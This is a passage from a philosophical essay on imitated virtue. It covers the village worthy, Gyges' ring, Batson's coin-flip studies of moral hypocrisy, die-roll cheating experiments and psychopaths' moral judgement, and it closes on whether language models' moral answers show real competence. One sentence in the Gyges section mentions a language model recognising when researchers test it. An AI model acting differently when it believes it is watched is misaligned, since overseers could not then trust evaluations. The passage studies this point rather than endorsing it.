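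Hills thinks that an act done without this understanding lacks moral worth, because the agent isn't responding to the reasons that make it right. In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch argues for deferring to someone whose moral judgement is more likely to be right than one's own, because this reduces the risk of wronging people. Suppose a new nurse can't decide whether it would be wrong to restrain a confused patient. If she decides alone when she could ask an experienced colleague, and gets it wrong, the patient will suffer for her mistake.

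Enoch's argument about what the nurse should do is convincing. Her asking is also some evidence of good character, since she wouldn't bother if she didn't care about the patient. But she still lacks something, because she won't know what to do when nobody is there to ask. A conscientious nurse would follow the advice and then ask for the reasons, much as Clara starts by believing her father.

An oral examiner would expose Eleanor's lack of understanding by asking for her reasons. Kant's shopkeeper has that understanding and would pass the examination, so his failing must be something else.

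### The village worthy, who has stopped learning

In *Analects* 17.13, Confucius condemns another kind of imitator, the "village worthy", as a thief of virtue. *Mencius* 7B37, written by followers of Confucius in the fourth or third century BC, explains why. The village worthy seems loyal, trustworthy and pure in his conduct, and anyone who wants to criticise him can find nothing to point to. Everyone likes him, and he believes that he is in the right. But he earns his good reputation by agreeing with whatever the people around him think, so he can never follow the true Way (the path of the ancient sage kings).

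Suppose the village shuns a family because the father once went to prison. The village worthy politely shuns them too, and his neighbours think no less of him. If the village later takes pity on the family, he will be among the first to bring them food, and someone who saw only this would call him kind.

Clara at twelve makes more mistakes than the village worthy, but she can be ashamed of them, and her father can correct her. The village worthy has no reason to change, because everyone approves of him, including himself. His case also shows that a stable disposition is not enough for virtue. He has a very stable disposition to do what people approve of, but it produces good results only when their standards are good.

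The village worthy doesn't fit neatly into either of the usual kinds of imitation. He wants approval, as a strategic imitator might, but he isn't hiding a plan, and he sincerely takes himself to be good. The passage in *Mencius* reports that Confucius hated things that seem to be what they are not, such as weeds that people might confuse with young grain. The danger on this account is that learners will take the village worthy as their model of virtue and become like him by copying him.

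This makes popularity a bad test of goodness. In *Analects* 13.24, a student asks Confucius about a man whom everyone in the village likes. Confucius says this is not enough, and that it would be better if the good villagers liked the man and the bad ones disliked him. The advice is sensible, but it only helps someone who can already tell which villagers are good.

### Whether anyone has a firm character

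Aristotle's requirement of a firm character also faces an empirical objection. Situationist philosophers, including Gilbert Harman and John Doris, argue that small changes in circumstances affect behaviour so much that few people can have the stable virtues Aristotle describes. Doris set out the case in *Lack of Character* (2002).

In one of their favourite experiments, published in 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson asked students at a theological seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students who had time to spare, 63 per cent offered some help, compared with 10 per cent of those who had been told they were late. Some of the students were going to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger, but this made no significant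 difference.

If being late for a talk can make future ministers less likely to help a stranger, perhaps nobody is reliably kind, and Clara's steadiness at twenty would fail when she was in a hurry. But Darley and Batson saw each student only once, so they could not tell whether the same students would usually help. They also suggested that some who hurried past felt torn, because the experimenter was depending on them to arrive on time. In 2004, Kamtekar replied that situationists treat a virtue as an isolated tendency to behave in one typical way, such as stopping whenever someone needs help. On the traditional view, a virtuous person has to weigh everything that matters in her situation. This reply may excuse a student who had a real conflict of duties, but arriving on time for a short talk is a weak reason to leave a man groaning in a doorway.

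A simpler reply is that Aristotle thought virtue was rare. He complained that most people prefer talking about goodness to practising it, and compared them to patients who listen carefully to their doctor and then ignore the advice. The experiments would damage his view more if they showed that nobody could become reliable through long practice, but Darley and Batson did not test that. Still, if firm virtue is as rare as situationists think, the decent people we know are mostly still learners, and we are often wrong to predict their actions from their characters alone.

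Doris concludes that if your spouse is away and a colleague you have been flirting with invites you to dinner, you should decline instead of relying on your character to keep you faithful. Aristotle similarly told learners to notice which pleasures tempt them most and to pull themselves hard in the other direction, as people do when they straighten warped wood.

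## Seeming just without being just

Kant's shopkeeper and the village worthy both behave well in front of people whose good opinion they want. If this is all that keeps them honest, we should be able to expose them by letting them think nobody is watching. Glaucon raises this idea in Plato's *Republic*, when he challenges Socrates to show that justice is worth having for its own sake and not only for the reputation it brings.

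### The ring and the two reputations

Glaucon begins with what he says is the common view of justice. It holds that the best thing would be to wrong others and escape punishment, and the worst would be to be wronged and unable to retaliate. Most people can't get away with wronging others, so they agree on laws against wronging anyone, and they call whatever the laws require just. On this view justice is a compromise, and anyone strong enough to ignore it would be mad to accept it.

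To support this, he tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd who served the king of Lydia. An earthquake opened the ground where Gyges was grazing his flock. He climbed down, found a corpse and took a gold ring from its finger. Later, sitting among the other shepherds, he happened to turn the ring's setting towards his palm, and they began to talk about him as if he had left. Once he was sure the ring made him invisible, he got himself sent to the court as a messenger, seduced the queen, killed the king with her help and took the throne.

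Glaucon imagines two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man. He predicts that both would steal and kill as they pleased, which would show that the just man had been just only because he had to be. If someone had the ring and never misused it, onlookers would think him a "most wretched idiot", but they would praise him to one another's faces for fear of being wronged themselves.

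Glaucon then compares two other lives. The perfectly unjust man is a master of his craft, like a good ship's pilot, and knows what he can get away with. He has the greatest reputation for justice, and if one of his crimes comes to light, he can talk his way out of it. The perfectly just man has the worst reputation and keeps it until he dies. Glaucon insists on the bad reputation because people would honour and reward a man who seemed just, and nobody could then tell whether he cared about justice itself or only about the honours and rewards.

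Glaucon wants Socrates to say which of the two men is happier, but the comparison also matters to anyone trying to tell them apart. Someone who chose between them as business partners by reputation would pick the unjust one. Trusting people with bad reputations wouldn't help, since many of them presumably deserve theirs. If a clever enough villain can earn as good a name as a just man, a good name can't show that someone isn't such a villain. Most real villains are less skilful. Socrates also accepts Glaucon's assumption only for the sake of argument, and he withdraws it near the end of the work, after claiming to have shown that a man should act justly whether or not he has the ring.

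The ring seems to offer better evidence than reputation does, but only if its wearer wrongly believes that he is unobserved and doesn't know he is being tested. Glaucon proposes to watch where desire leads the two men, and a man who knows that somebody can see him has lost the ring's protection. If Gyges had suspected that one of the king's guards could see him, he might have remained a shepherd. The test would also fail with a wearer who thinks that the gods see everything, or with a language model that recognises when researchers are testing it.

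It is also a severe test. The power to take a kingdom might corrupt a shepherd who had been sincerely honest all his life, but his earlier honesty would still have been real. Psychologists have tried something similar with much smaller temptations.

### A coin behind a closed door

*In a Very Different Voice* (Daniel Batson and colleagues, 1997) reported three small studies of 80 female undergraduates. Each student had to divide two tasks between herself and another participant. One was easy and came with a chance to win 30 dollars in a raffle, while the other was dull and earned nothing extra. She decided alone behind a closed door, and the researchers told her that the other participant would not know that anyone had assigned the tasks.

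In the first study the researchers did not mention morality, and 16 of the 20 students took the good task. Sie (2015), in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*, reports that these students rated their choice an average of 4.4 on a scale where 9 meant morally right. The few who gave the good task away rated their choice above 8. Most of the students had evidently not done what they thought best.

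The researchers then told another 20 students that earlier participants had thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance, and left each of them a coin to flip if she wished. Ten students flipped it. If all ten had followed the result, about five would have given the good task away, but only one did. Nine of the ten who didn't flip also took the good task. Flipping the coin therefore didn't change how the tasks were divided, but it greatly changed how the students saw themselves. Those who took the good task after flipping rated their choice at 7.11 on average, compared with 3.56 for those who took it without flipping.

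Batson calls the motive behind this pattern moral hypocrisy: wanting to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifices of being moral. He contrasts it with moral integrity, which is wanting to be moral. Sie describes a variation in which the other participant would learn how the student had decided. More students used the coin (80 per cent), but they divided the tasks no more fairly.

In *Moral hypocrisy* (2002), Batson, Thompson and Chen tested whether the flippers' ratings were high only because some had won the flip honestly. They secretly watched students through a tiny gap in the paper covering a window. Students who flipped the coin and then cheated rated their choice at 5.56, still higher than the 3.89 from those who took the good task without flipping. The study also met the condition that Glaucon's ring requires, because the students wrongly thought they were alone.

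### What nine flips out of ten reveal

Researchers who cannot watch the coin flips have to estimate dishonesty from the total number of favourable results. Suppose that a dishonest flipper takes the good task however the coin lands, while an honest one obeys the coin and so gets it half the time. If *d* is the share of flippers who are dishonest, the share who end up with the good task is *d* + (1 − *d*)/2. In Batson's study this was nine out of ten, which makes *d* 80 per cent.

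A typical group of ten flippers would then contain eight dishonest students and two honest ones. All eight dishonest students would take the good task, and so would one of the honest ones. A student who reports a favourable flip therefore has a one-in-nine chance of being honest.

But the coin would have favoured about four of the eight dishonest students anyway. Those four would have flipped it and obeyed the result, as an honest winner does. They differ from honest winners only in what they would have done if they had lost, so even a researcher watching through the spyhole couldn't tell them apart.

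Ten flips is also a small sample. A fair coin would favour the flipper in at least nine of ten flips only about 1 per cent of the time, so luck is a poor explanation. But the result is compatible with a long-run rate of favourable outcomes anywhere from about 56 per cent to over 99 per cent, so the share of dishonest flippers could be as low as 11 per cent or close to 100. The pattern recurred in later versions of the experiment, which makes the lowest figures less plausible. The calculation also leaves out the nine students who selfishly took the good task without flipping, and so weren't imitating fairness.

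We would learn more about each person from more flips. An honest flipper wins ten times in a row only about once in 1,024 attempts, so a student who claimed ten straight wins would look very suspicious. A careful liar would report some losses, but to match an honest person's record he would have to report them about half the time. He would then gain nothing on average unless he saved his lies for the flips that mattered most to him.

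A researcher can also rig the draw. *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* reports a newer version of the task with 211 students, in which a computer draw that appears random always assigns the student a set of maths problems. Anyone who asks for the draw and then reports getting the more pleasant picture-matching game has ignored the result. Since nobody can win the draw by luck, everyone who would cheat after a loss must either cheat or accept the maths.

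### A die and five francs

In *Lies in Disguise* (2013), Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi gave students in Zurich more possible lies to choose from. Each student rolled a die in private and reported the first number. Reporting a number from 1 to 5 earned that many Swiss francs, and reporting a 6 earned nothing. The researchers asked the students to keep rolling, supposedly to check that the die was fair, so that no one could tell from the die what the first roll had been.

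If everyone had been honest, about 16.7 per cent of participants would have claimed each of the six payoffs. Among the 389 first-time participants, 35 per cent claimed five francs and 27.2 per cent claimed four, while only 6.4 per cent claimed nothing.

An honest student rolls a 6, and so claims nothing, one time in six. If nobody lies to lose money, the 6.4 per cent who claimed nothing were all telling the truth, and honest students should make up about six times that share, or about 39 per cent of the group. This is an upper limit, because some students may have claimed nothing after rolling a better number.

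The claims of five francs put an upper limit on the share of students who lied as much as they could. About 16.7 per cent of students would have rolled a 5, which leaves 18.3 per cent who claimed five francs after rolling something else. A student who always claims the maximum has a five-in-six chance of needing to lie, so such students make up at most 22 per cent of the total (18.3 × 6/5).

Neither group explains why so many students claimed four francs. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimate that about a fifth of the students lied without claiming the maximum, and suggest that some of them were disguising the lie. When the researchers asked 41 newcomers to guess what others had reported, 25 expected fewer than a sixth of the reports to be four francs, so they would have had little reason to suspect a student who claimed that amount. Some students may also have wanted to avoid seeming greedy.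 When 34 others could choose a payment without rolling a die, five took less than the maximum.

A claim of five francs reveals little about the student who made it. If everyone who rolled a 5 reported it, about 48 per cent of these claims were true. But only about 18 per cent of all five-franc claims came from students who would have told the truth after any roll. The other true claims came from students who rolled a 5 but would have lied after at least some other rolls. In *Do altruists lie less?*, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2019) say the method is a simple way to measure cheating in a group but is less suitable for identifying individuals.

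These results count against Glaucon's prediction that nobody would stay honest when it was safe to cheat. So does Abeler and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of many similar experiments, in which people gave up on average about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Glaucon could reply that five francs, worth about four dollars at the time, is much less tempting than a kingdom. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi found much the same pattern when they tripled the payments, but fifteen francs is still too little to answer that objection.

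Practice affected claims more than money did. Among 111 students who took part twice, the share claiming four or five francs rose from 52 per cent the first time to 77 per cent the second. Some may have needed one round to be convinced that nobody could catch them. If so, the first-round results overestimate how many would be honest when sure of not being caught. But 25 of these students claimed three francs or less the second time, and their first-round claims had been spread almost evenly over the six payoffs, as honest claims would be. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi infer that at least 35 per cent of the repeat participants were honest whatever they rolled.

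### When the agent is also the audience

In another version of the die-roll study, each student took her winnings from an envelope of five coins, sealed up the rest and dropped it anonymously into a box, so not even the experimenter could learn what any particular student had taken. The students still took four coins more often than honest rolling would explain, and their behaviour did not differ significantly from that of students whose envelopes the experimenter could identify. They seem unlikely to have left a coin behind to impress anyone, and Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suggest that they wanted to keep a good opinion of themselves.

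A person wearing a ring of invisibility is still his own audience because he knows what he does, but he may be able to mislead himself about it. Batson and colleagues tested two ways of doing so in *Moral Hypocrisy: Appearing Moral to Oneself Without Being So* (1999). A student might misread the result of the coin flip, for instance by deciding only after the coin landed that heads meant the good task was hers. Or she might know the result but avoid comparing what she did with what she thought was fair.

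To rule out misreading, the researchers labelled the sides of the coin to show who would get the good task, but the flippers divided the tasks no more fairly than before. The researchers then put up a mirror to encourage the students to compare their behaviour with their own standards, because earlier research had found that people cheat less when made more aware of themselves. Sie reports that the flips then stopped favouring the flippers, and only 62 per cent of those who didn't flip took the good task. Since a mirror doesn't add an observer, its effect suggests that the students had avoided thinking about a standard they already accepted.

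But when the researchers had not mentioned fairness beforehand, the mirror led students to behave less morally. They changed their standards to fit what they did. Four said the most moral choice was to take the good task themselves, and five said there was no morally right way to divide the tasks. Self-awareness can evidently help people excuse selfishness as well as avoid it.

Self-deception fits poorly into either strategic or rote imitation. A strategic imitator knows he is putting on an act, and a rote imitator doesn't grasp the reasons for what she does. A student who flips the coin but ignores the result understands why an equal chance is fair, but she may sincerely believe that she has been fair because she flipped it. If questioned, she would give an honest but mistaken account of herself, and observers who trusted her sincerity would share the mistake.

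May (2017), in *Getting Less Cynical about Virtue*, finds this somewhat encouraging. If the students cared only about the raffle and expected nobody to find out, they had no reason to bother with the coin. They could have taken the good task openly, as others did. May argues that people need to justify themselves in private only if they care about being moral, and that guilt over breaking one's own principles makes sense only for someone who does. He thinks the students were probably motivated by both self-interest and a real concern for morality.

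*Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?*, which reports three studies with 256 participants, points to a more cynical explanation. People were willing to let a coin decide how to divide money only if they could fudge the result. Someone who makes sure in advance that she can fudge it seems to know quite well what she is doing. Participants in Batson's studies might also have flipped the coin in case the experimenters found out whether they had, as the experimenters did in the spyhole study.

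May's argument still counts against the claim that these people cared nothing about morality, but it shows less about how much they cared. A man who avoids his doctor to keep believing he is healthy cares about his health, but he puts protecting that belief ahead of his health. The student who ignores the coin seems to treat fairness the same way.

### Weakness or fraud

It may seem harsh to accuse anyone of fraud over a raffle ticket, and Sie doubts that the students who took the good task did anything wrong. Suppose two people kneel to help a stranger pick up dropped groceries, and both notice an expensive bracelet on the pavement at the same moment. It would be awkward for one of them to grab it, because they have an equal claim. But if one finds it before the other arrives, she doesn't seem obliged to offer the latecomer an equal chance. Similarly, a student who gets to assign the tasks,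 and who will never meet the other participant, may reasonably think she is simply lucky.

On this view, the students gave themselves low ratings because they compared their choice with what an ideally generous person would do. The researchers had also prompted them to think about the principle of equal chances. People who don't have this ideal in mind may judge the same choice differently. In a study described in Live Science's *Why We're All Moral Hypocrites*, 85 per cent of 42 people declined to let a computer assign the tasks at random, gave themselves the easier one and thought this was fair.

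Sie's objection is a good defence of students who took the good task without flipping the coin, but a weaker one of those who flipped, lost and took it anyway. Even if nobody had to flip the coin, a student who uses it to decide and then ignores the result can't claim credit for being fair.

A student who flips a coin to decide who gets the good task, loses, and takes it anyway may be weak rather than fraudulent. She might intend to obey the coin and give in only when she sees that she has lost, like Aristotle's man who believes he shouldn't eat the sweets and eats them. Batson and Thompson's *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* (2001) calls this overpowered integrity. A fraud never meant to accept an unfavourable result. Both students end up with the good task after the same flip, so counting favourable results can't distinguish them.

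To find out what people intended before the flip, Batson and colleagues let participants have the experimenter flip the coin, which would commit them to the result. Sie reports that 80 per cent of those who decided to use a coin chose this option, which suggests that most of them meant to be fair. When the dull task carried a threat of mild electric shocks, the figure fell to 25 per cent, and half of the participants simply gave themselves the good task.

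Batson (2008) concludes in *Moral masquerades*, a review of this research, that he and his colleagues had found little evidence of moral integrity. The 80 per cent who gave up control of the coin seem to be some evidence of it, even if their integrity was too weak to survive the threat of shocks. But this follow-up was unpublished, and it conflicts with the finding that people accepted a coin only when they could fudge the result. The two experiments used different rewards, so the disagreement may reflect what people stood to lose. Neither gives a reliable estimate of how many cheats are weak and how many are frauds.

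The experimenter's offer to flip the coin still separates them better than watching a private flip does. Someone who wants to be fair but doubts her own resolve has good reason to accept, while someone who only wants to seem fair has good reason to flip the coin herself.

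## Psychopathic offenders and tests of moral judgement

The students who flipped a coin and then ignored the result still thought an equal chance was fair, and most of them probably cared about fairness to some extent. The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described people who seem to lack even that much concern. The patients in his book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) could talk about right and wrong as well as anyone, but what they said had little effect on what they did. Cleckley compared them to people with a language disorder who speak fluently although their words have lost their meaning. *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* summarises the traits he described, which include superficial charm, dishonesty, a lack of guilt and a failure to learn from punishment.

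Researchers usually measure this condition, now called psychopathy, with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which has twenty items and a usual cut-off of 30 out of 40. Assessors rely on criminal and medical records as well as an interview, which is sensible because the people they assess may be good at lying.

Kant's shopkeeper is honest for the wrong reason, but nobody doubts that he believes cheating is wrong. It is less clear that psychopaths believe this. When a psychopathic swindler says "I shouldn't have robbed her", he may be making a moral judgement that he doesn't care about, or he may only be repeating what other people say.

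### Wrong even if the teacher allows it

Psychologists have tested the moral judgement of psychopathic offenders with the moral/conventional task, which was originally designed for children. The researcher describes a transgression and asks whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Most children say that talking in class would then be acceptable, but that pulling another child's hair would still be wrong. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2013) reports that children as young as three reliably draw this distinction.

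In 1995 the British psychologist James Blair gave the task to ten psychopathic men and ten others. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* notes that all of them were patients in psychiatric hospitals whom the law classed as having a "psychopathic disorder". Blair used the checklist to divide them into the two groups. He thought that children learn what is special about moral rules by getting upset when other people are distressed. Psychopaths react little to other people's distress, so he predicted that they would treat moral rules as conventions and say that hitting someone was fine if an authority permitted it.

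The psychopaths did fail to draw the distinction, but in the opposite direction. They said breaches of convention would be wrong even with permission, as if talking in class were as bad as hitting someone. They also mentioned the victim's welfare less often when explaining their answers. Blair suggested these men insisted that nobody should ever break any rule because they wanted to show that they had reformed, which would make them strategic imitators who exaggerated.

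Blair's explanation is plausible, but it makes the result hard to interpret. One inmate might think the rule against hitting waiters is just another rule, like a ban on wearing pyjamas in a restaurant, while another sees the difference. If both hope for early release, both may say that each act is wrong no matter who permits it, and the researcher can't tell them apart. Levy mentions a third possibility, that psychopaths really do regard every rule as a moral one.

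Younger offenders seem to make the opposite mistake from adults. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) reports that psychopathic juveniles tended to judge most acts permissible, while psychopathic adults judged most of them forbidden. *Do juvenile offenders have different morals*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, also describes broader abnormalities in moral reasoning among juveniles than among adults. It suggests that moral reasoning may mature with age, or that adults may have become better at making a good impression.

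The task itself also has a problem. Researchers assumed that moral rules are the serious ones, that they protect people's welfare and that no authority can waive them, but Levy points out that these features don't always go together. Pinching someone hurts, but it is probably less serious than parking across a motorway entrance at rush hour. Some religious believers think that acts are wrong because God forbids them, which makes all of morality depend on an authority. These believers still have moral beliefs, even if they might give unusual answers on the task.

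### Taking away the advantage of severity

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task so that calling everything wrong would no longer help. (Aharoni later led the study that compared GPT-4's moral judgements with students'.) The researchers tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy and healthy people who were not in prison. They gave each participant sixteen scenarios, explained in advance that half described acts that most people would consider wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked which ones these were.

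Someone who put all sixteen acts in the moral category would get eight right, which is no better than guessing. So a prisoner who wanted to make a good impression had to try to sort the acts correctly. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to infer that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

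The design supports this careful conclusion. A person can pretend to be worse at sorting the acts than he is, as some of Blair's patients may have done, but nobody can consistently sort them correctly without being able to tell them apart. In this respect the ability resembles intelligence, which Block thought nobody could feign perfectly without being intelligent.

However, people may be able to sort acts without making moral judgements. Levy argues that the new instructions changed the question. Blair asked his patients what they themselves thought, whereas Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl asked what most people would think. An anthropologist can predict which acts a community will condemn without condemning any of them herself. Levy thinks a psychopath could do well in the same way, by noticing how other people use moral words. He adds that IQ accounted for 54 per cent of the variation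 in performance, which we would expect if participants were working out a pattern.

He also complains that knowing exactly half of the acts are moral breaches makes the test easier. A prisoner who recognised all eight breaches of convention, and knew nothing about the others, would still get a perfect score, because the remaining eight must be the moral ones. Total psychopathy scores made no difference, but prisoners who scored higher on the emotional component of the checklist did somewhat worse. Levy suggests that they had to rely on their own feelings when cleverness was not enough.

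Removing the reward for severity therefore stopped prisoners from gaining by pretending to condemn everything. But a prisoner who had merely learned what other people condemn could still do as well as one who agreed with them.

### Dilemmas without an obvious answer

Cima and colleagues provide a different sort of evidence. They used 21 dilemmas, many of which divide ordinary people, and it is harder to give the expected answer when people disagree about what it is. Seven of the dilemmas involved impersonal harm, like diverting the boxcar in Garcia and colleagues' study, and the other fourteen involved personal harm, like pushing the man off the bridge.

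Cima and colleagues compared 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders and 35 men who had no convictions. All three groups were more willing to cause impersonal harm than personal harm, and their answers did not differ significantly. In a separate stress test, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other men but not in the psychopaths. Cima and colleagues concluded that people don't need normal emotions to make normal moral judgements, and that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

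To check whether the psychopaths might be lying, the researchers also asked all the men direct questions, such as how important it is to keep a promise to a friend, and again found no significant difference. This is a weak check, since anyone who wanted to seem decent would know what to say. The dilemmas are harder to fake, because it isn't obvious which answer would impress a psychiatrist.

There are two other reasons for caution. First, the study had only 14 psychopaths, so it would probably have missed anything but a large difference. In four of the dilemmas in which the harm would benefit other people, the psychopaths were more willing to cause it by 20 to 40 percentage points. Second, Cima and colleagues asked the men whether they would do the act, not whether it would be right, and the answers can differ. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*,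 a 2013 study of French students, found that those with more psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice someone but judged it no more acceptable than the other students did.

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The studies used either dilemmas like these or questionnaires that focus on people's reasons. In the best-known questionnaire example, a man can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. Whether or not participants say he should steal it, they score higher if they give weight to principles such as the value of life than if they think mainly about his interests.

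The average correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was small, at 0.14 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With a correlation of this size, we would expect about 54 or 55 per cent of people who are more psychopathic than average to also be more unusual than average in their moral judgements, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies but only 0.03 in unpublished ones, so 0.14 may be too high, though this gap could be due to chance.

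A study could also easily miss a correlation this small. Marshall and colleagues did not include the moral/conventional task, but if psychopathy affects performance on it about as much as it affects the measures they did include, a study of 109 people would find a significant relation less than a third of the time. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl's result is good evidence against a severe deficit, but it does not rule out a mild one.

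Fewer than one in ten of the people in the meta-analysis came from forensic or psychiatric samples. Most of the rest were students or members of the public who had filled in questionnaires about their own personalities. Marshall and colleagues found no significant difference between these types of sample, but they warn that they had too few studies to detect one reliably.

Researchers also had to decide which answers to count as abnormal, just as someone had to with the driverless car. Marshall and colleagues counted a greater willingness to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of deviant judgement, though they acknowledge that a utilitarian would often call the sacrifice correct.

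### Mixed results since the meta-analysis

In 2020 Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths reviewed the research and found no consistent, well-replicated evidence that psychopaths judge moral questions abnormally. But the usual dilemmas may be too crude to reveal a problem. Someone who refuses to push a man off a bridge to save five others may respect the rule against killing or may just be reluctant to do anything, while someone who would push him may want to save the five or may not mind killing.

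*Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, a study of 443 people, used a set of dilemmas designed to separate these motives. A moral norm forbids acting in some dilemmas and requires it in others, and the benefits of acting are sometimes greater than the costs and sometimes smaller. Researchers can compare a person's answers across the set to estimate how much consequences, norms and a general preference for doing nothing influence her. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to norms.

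Two other studies suggest why simpler tests might miss a difference. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) found that separate components of psychopathy were related to moral decisions in opposite ways, so their effects could cancel out in a total score. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) found that people high in psychopathy differed from others in judging acts that frighten someone, but hardly at all in judging acts that cause physical harm. Someone who cares little about other people's fear can still learn from a list of rules that it is wrong to injure people, but may find it harder to see what is wrong with making a threat.

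Levy's objection to the forced-choice task also suggests comparing what people personally find acceptable with what they think society accepts. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes a study of American online workers that did this by asking some participants whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. If psychopathic people judge differently only because they misunderstand what society accepts, their psychopathy should affect the answers to both questions equally. If they understand society's standards but don't share them, it should affect only their personal answers. The results indicated that both explanations were partly true.

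People with psychopathic traits seem to know most of what others consider wrong, but they don't fully agree with it. This modest finding concerns a tendency in the general public, and it doesn't establish what a severely psychopathic prisoner means when he says that robbery is wrong.

### Moral judgement in inverted commas

A hypothetical prisoner called Paul cheated a widow out of her savings. He sorts all sixteen acts correctly. He says that cheating her was wrong, and when an examiner asks why, he explains that she trusted him and can no longer heat her house. He has nothing to gain from the interview, so he isn't lying to impress anyone. But he feels no reluctance to do the same thing again.

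Many philosophers, known as motivational internalists, would say that Paul has not made a moral judgement. They hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong is necessarily motivated not to do it. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the British philosopher R. M. Hare argued that moral words are used mainly to guide choices. On his view, someone who sincerely agrees that he ought to repay a debt must also accept the instruction to repay it, and will do so if he can. If he feels no pressure to repay it, Hare thinks he may be using "ought" in inverted commas, meaning only that repaying the debt is what people call right, much as an atheist might call a certain day holy.

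On this view, Paul's moral judgement is itself an imitation, because he has not judged anything to be wrong. The shopkeeper was honest and gave a false impression only of his reasons.

Michael Smith defends a weaker connection in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He holds that someone who judges an act to be right will be motivated to do it unless she is practically irrational. A woman with severe depression may know that she ought to visit her sick father and still feel no inclination to go. Smith can say that she has made a real judgement and that her illness stops it from motivating her. He could say the same about Paul if Paul's indifference is a failure of rationality.

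Smith's main argument is about what happens when people change their minds. If a friend convinces a good person that eating meat is wrong, she usually becomes at least somewhat inclined to stop. An internalist can explain this easily because, for an internalist, being inclined to stop is part of what it is for a rational person to make that judgement. Anyone who denies the connection needs another explanation of why her motives follow her opinions. The obvious candidate is a general desire to do whatever is right, but Smith objects that a good person cares directly about animals or friends, not just about rightness.

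### Judging sincerely without caring

Externalists accept that moral judgements usually motivate people, but hold that a judgement moves someone only if she also has a suitable desire, such as sympathy or the wish to do right. David Brink argued for this view in *Externalist Moral Realism* (1986). His main example is the amoralist, who recognises what morality requires and sees no reason to care. We can imagine someone asking "Why should I do what's right?" and meaning it. If Hare is correct, a person who doesn't care about morality can't really ask this, because by "right" he means only what others call right.

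We can also imagine an amoralist who disagrees with everyone around him. Suppose Paul lives in a society that approves of cheating widows. He examines the arguments, concludes that it is wrong, and goes on cheating widows anyway. By "wrong" he can't simply mean that other people call it wrong, because they don't. This seems a strong objection to the inverted-commas explanation, at least in its simplest form. Hare's defenders could answer that Paul is applying a standard that some other group accepts, or one that his neighbours would accept if they were consistent.

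Smith answers differently. He imagines someone blind from birth who uses colour words accurately because a machine lets her feel differences in the light that objects reflect. Some philosophers would say that she has our concept of red, others that she has only found a reliable way to use the word. Her accuracy can't settle this, since both sides accept that she is accurate. Smith says that, in the same way, an externalist can't prove that an amoralist makes real moral judgements by pointing out that he uses moral words correctly.

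For Brink, Paul's moral judgement is genuine and he lacks only concern for what he knows. For Hare, the same words and indifference amount to an imitation of moral judgement, and Smith could accept either description. All three could agree about everything Paul says, feels and does, so another experiment on him wouldn't settle the disagreement. Some philosophers reject the choice and describe psychopaths' capacity for moral judgement as impaired but not absent.

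Experiments can still show whether any real offender is like Paul. Internalists claim only that a moral judgement carries some motivation, which stronger desires can outweigh. A prisoner's crimes therefore don't prove that he was unmoved by his moral judgements, just as eating the sweets didn't prove that Aristotle's weak-willed man had no wish to resist them. Cima and colleagues' conclusion that psychopaths "don't care" goes beyond their evidence, because neither the dilemmas nor the cortisol test measured whether judging an act wrong made anyone at all reluctant to do it.

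Research could also show that psychopaths don't hold the moral beliefs they express. Levy predicts that if they have nothing to gain from making a good impression, and researchers ask the right questions, they will deny that some moral rules apply to them. His argument doesn't depend on internalism. If a prisoner says that fraud is wrong but believes only that other people think so, even an externalist should agree that he is not making the judgement his words express. Paul is a problem for philosophers because he is assumed to believe what he says, but it is still uncertain how many psychopaths do.

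The answer may affect both whether Paul is a good person and whether he is a moral agent at all. Levy argues that we should largely excuse at least some psychopaths, partly because they have trouble imagining their own pasts and futures, and so can't grasp what it is to harm a person, as opposed to an animal that lives mostly in the present. This seems doubtful for a swindler who spends months learning what a widow hopes for and fears. Levy acknowledges that other philosophers think an offender may be responsible as long as he knows he is breaking the rules, or his act shows contempt for his victim's interests. Paul meets both conditions even if Hare is right that he has never made a moral judgement.

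## Language models and the search for competence behind moral answers

Nobody can be sure what a swindler like Paul means when he says it was wrong to cheat the widow. A language model can say the same thing and give the same reasons. Its answer is even harder to interpret because, given how engineers build these models, we would expect a good answer whatever lay behind it.

Engineers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, including novels, sermons, advice columns and philosophy papers, which contain many explanations of why things are wrong. They then train it further to give answers that human raters approve of or that follow written guidelines. If someone asks such a model whether she may lie to a colleague to avoid embarrassment, it will probably reply that honesty builds trust and that deception damages relationships. A model that had weighed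 those considerations would say this, but so would one that had only picked up how people usually answer. The reply is therefore weak evidence of which kind of model wrote it.

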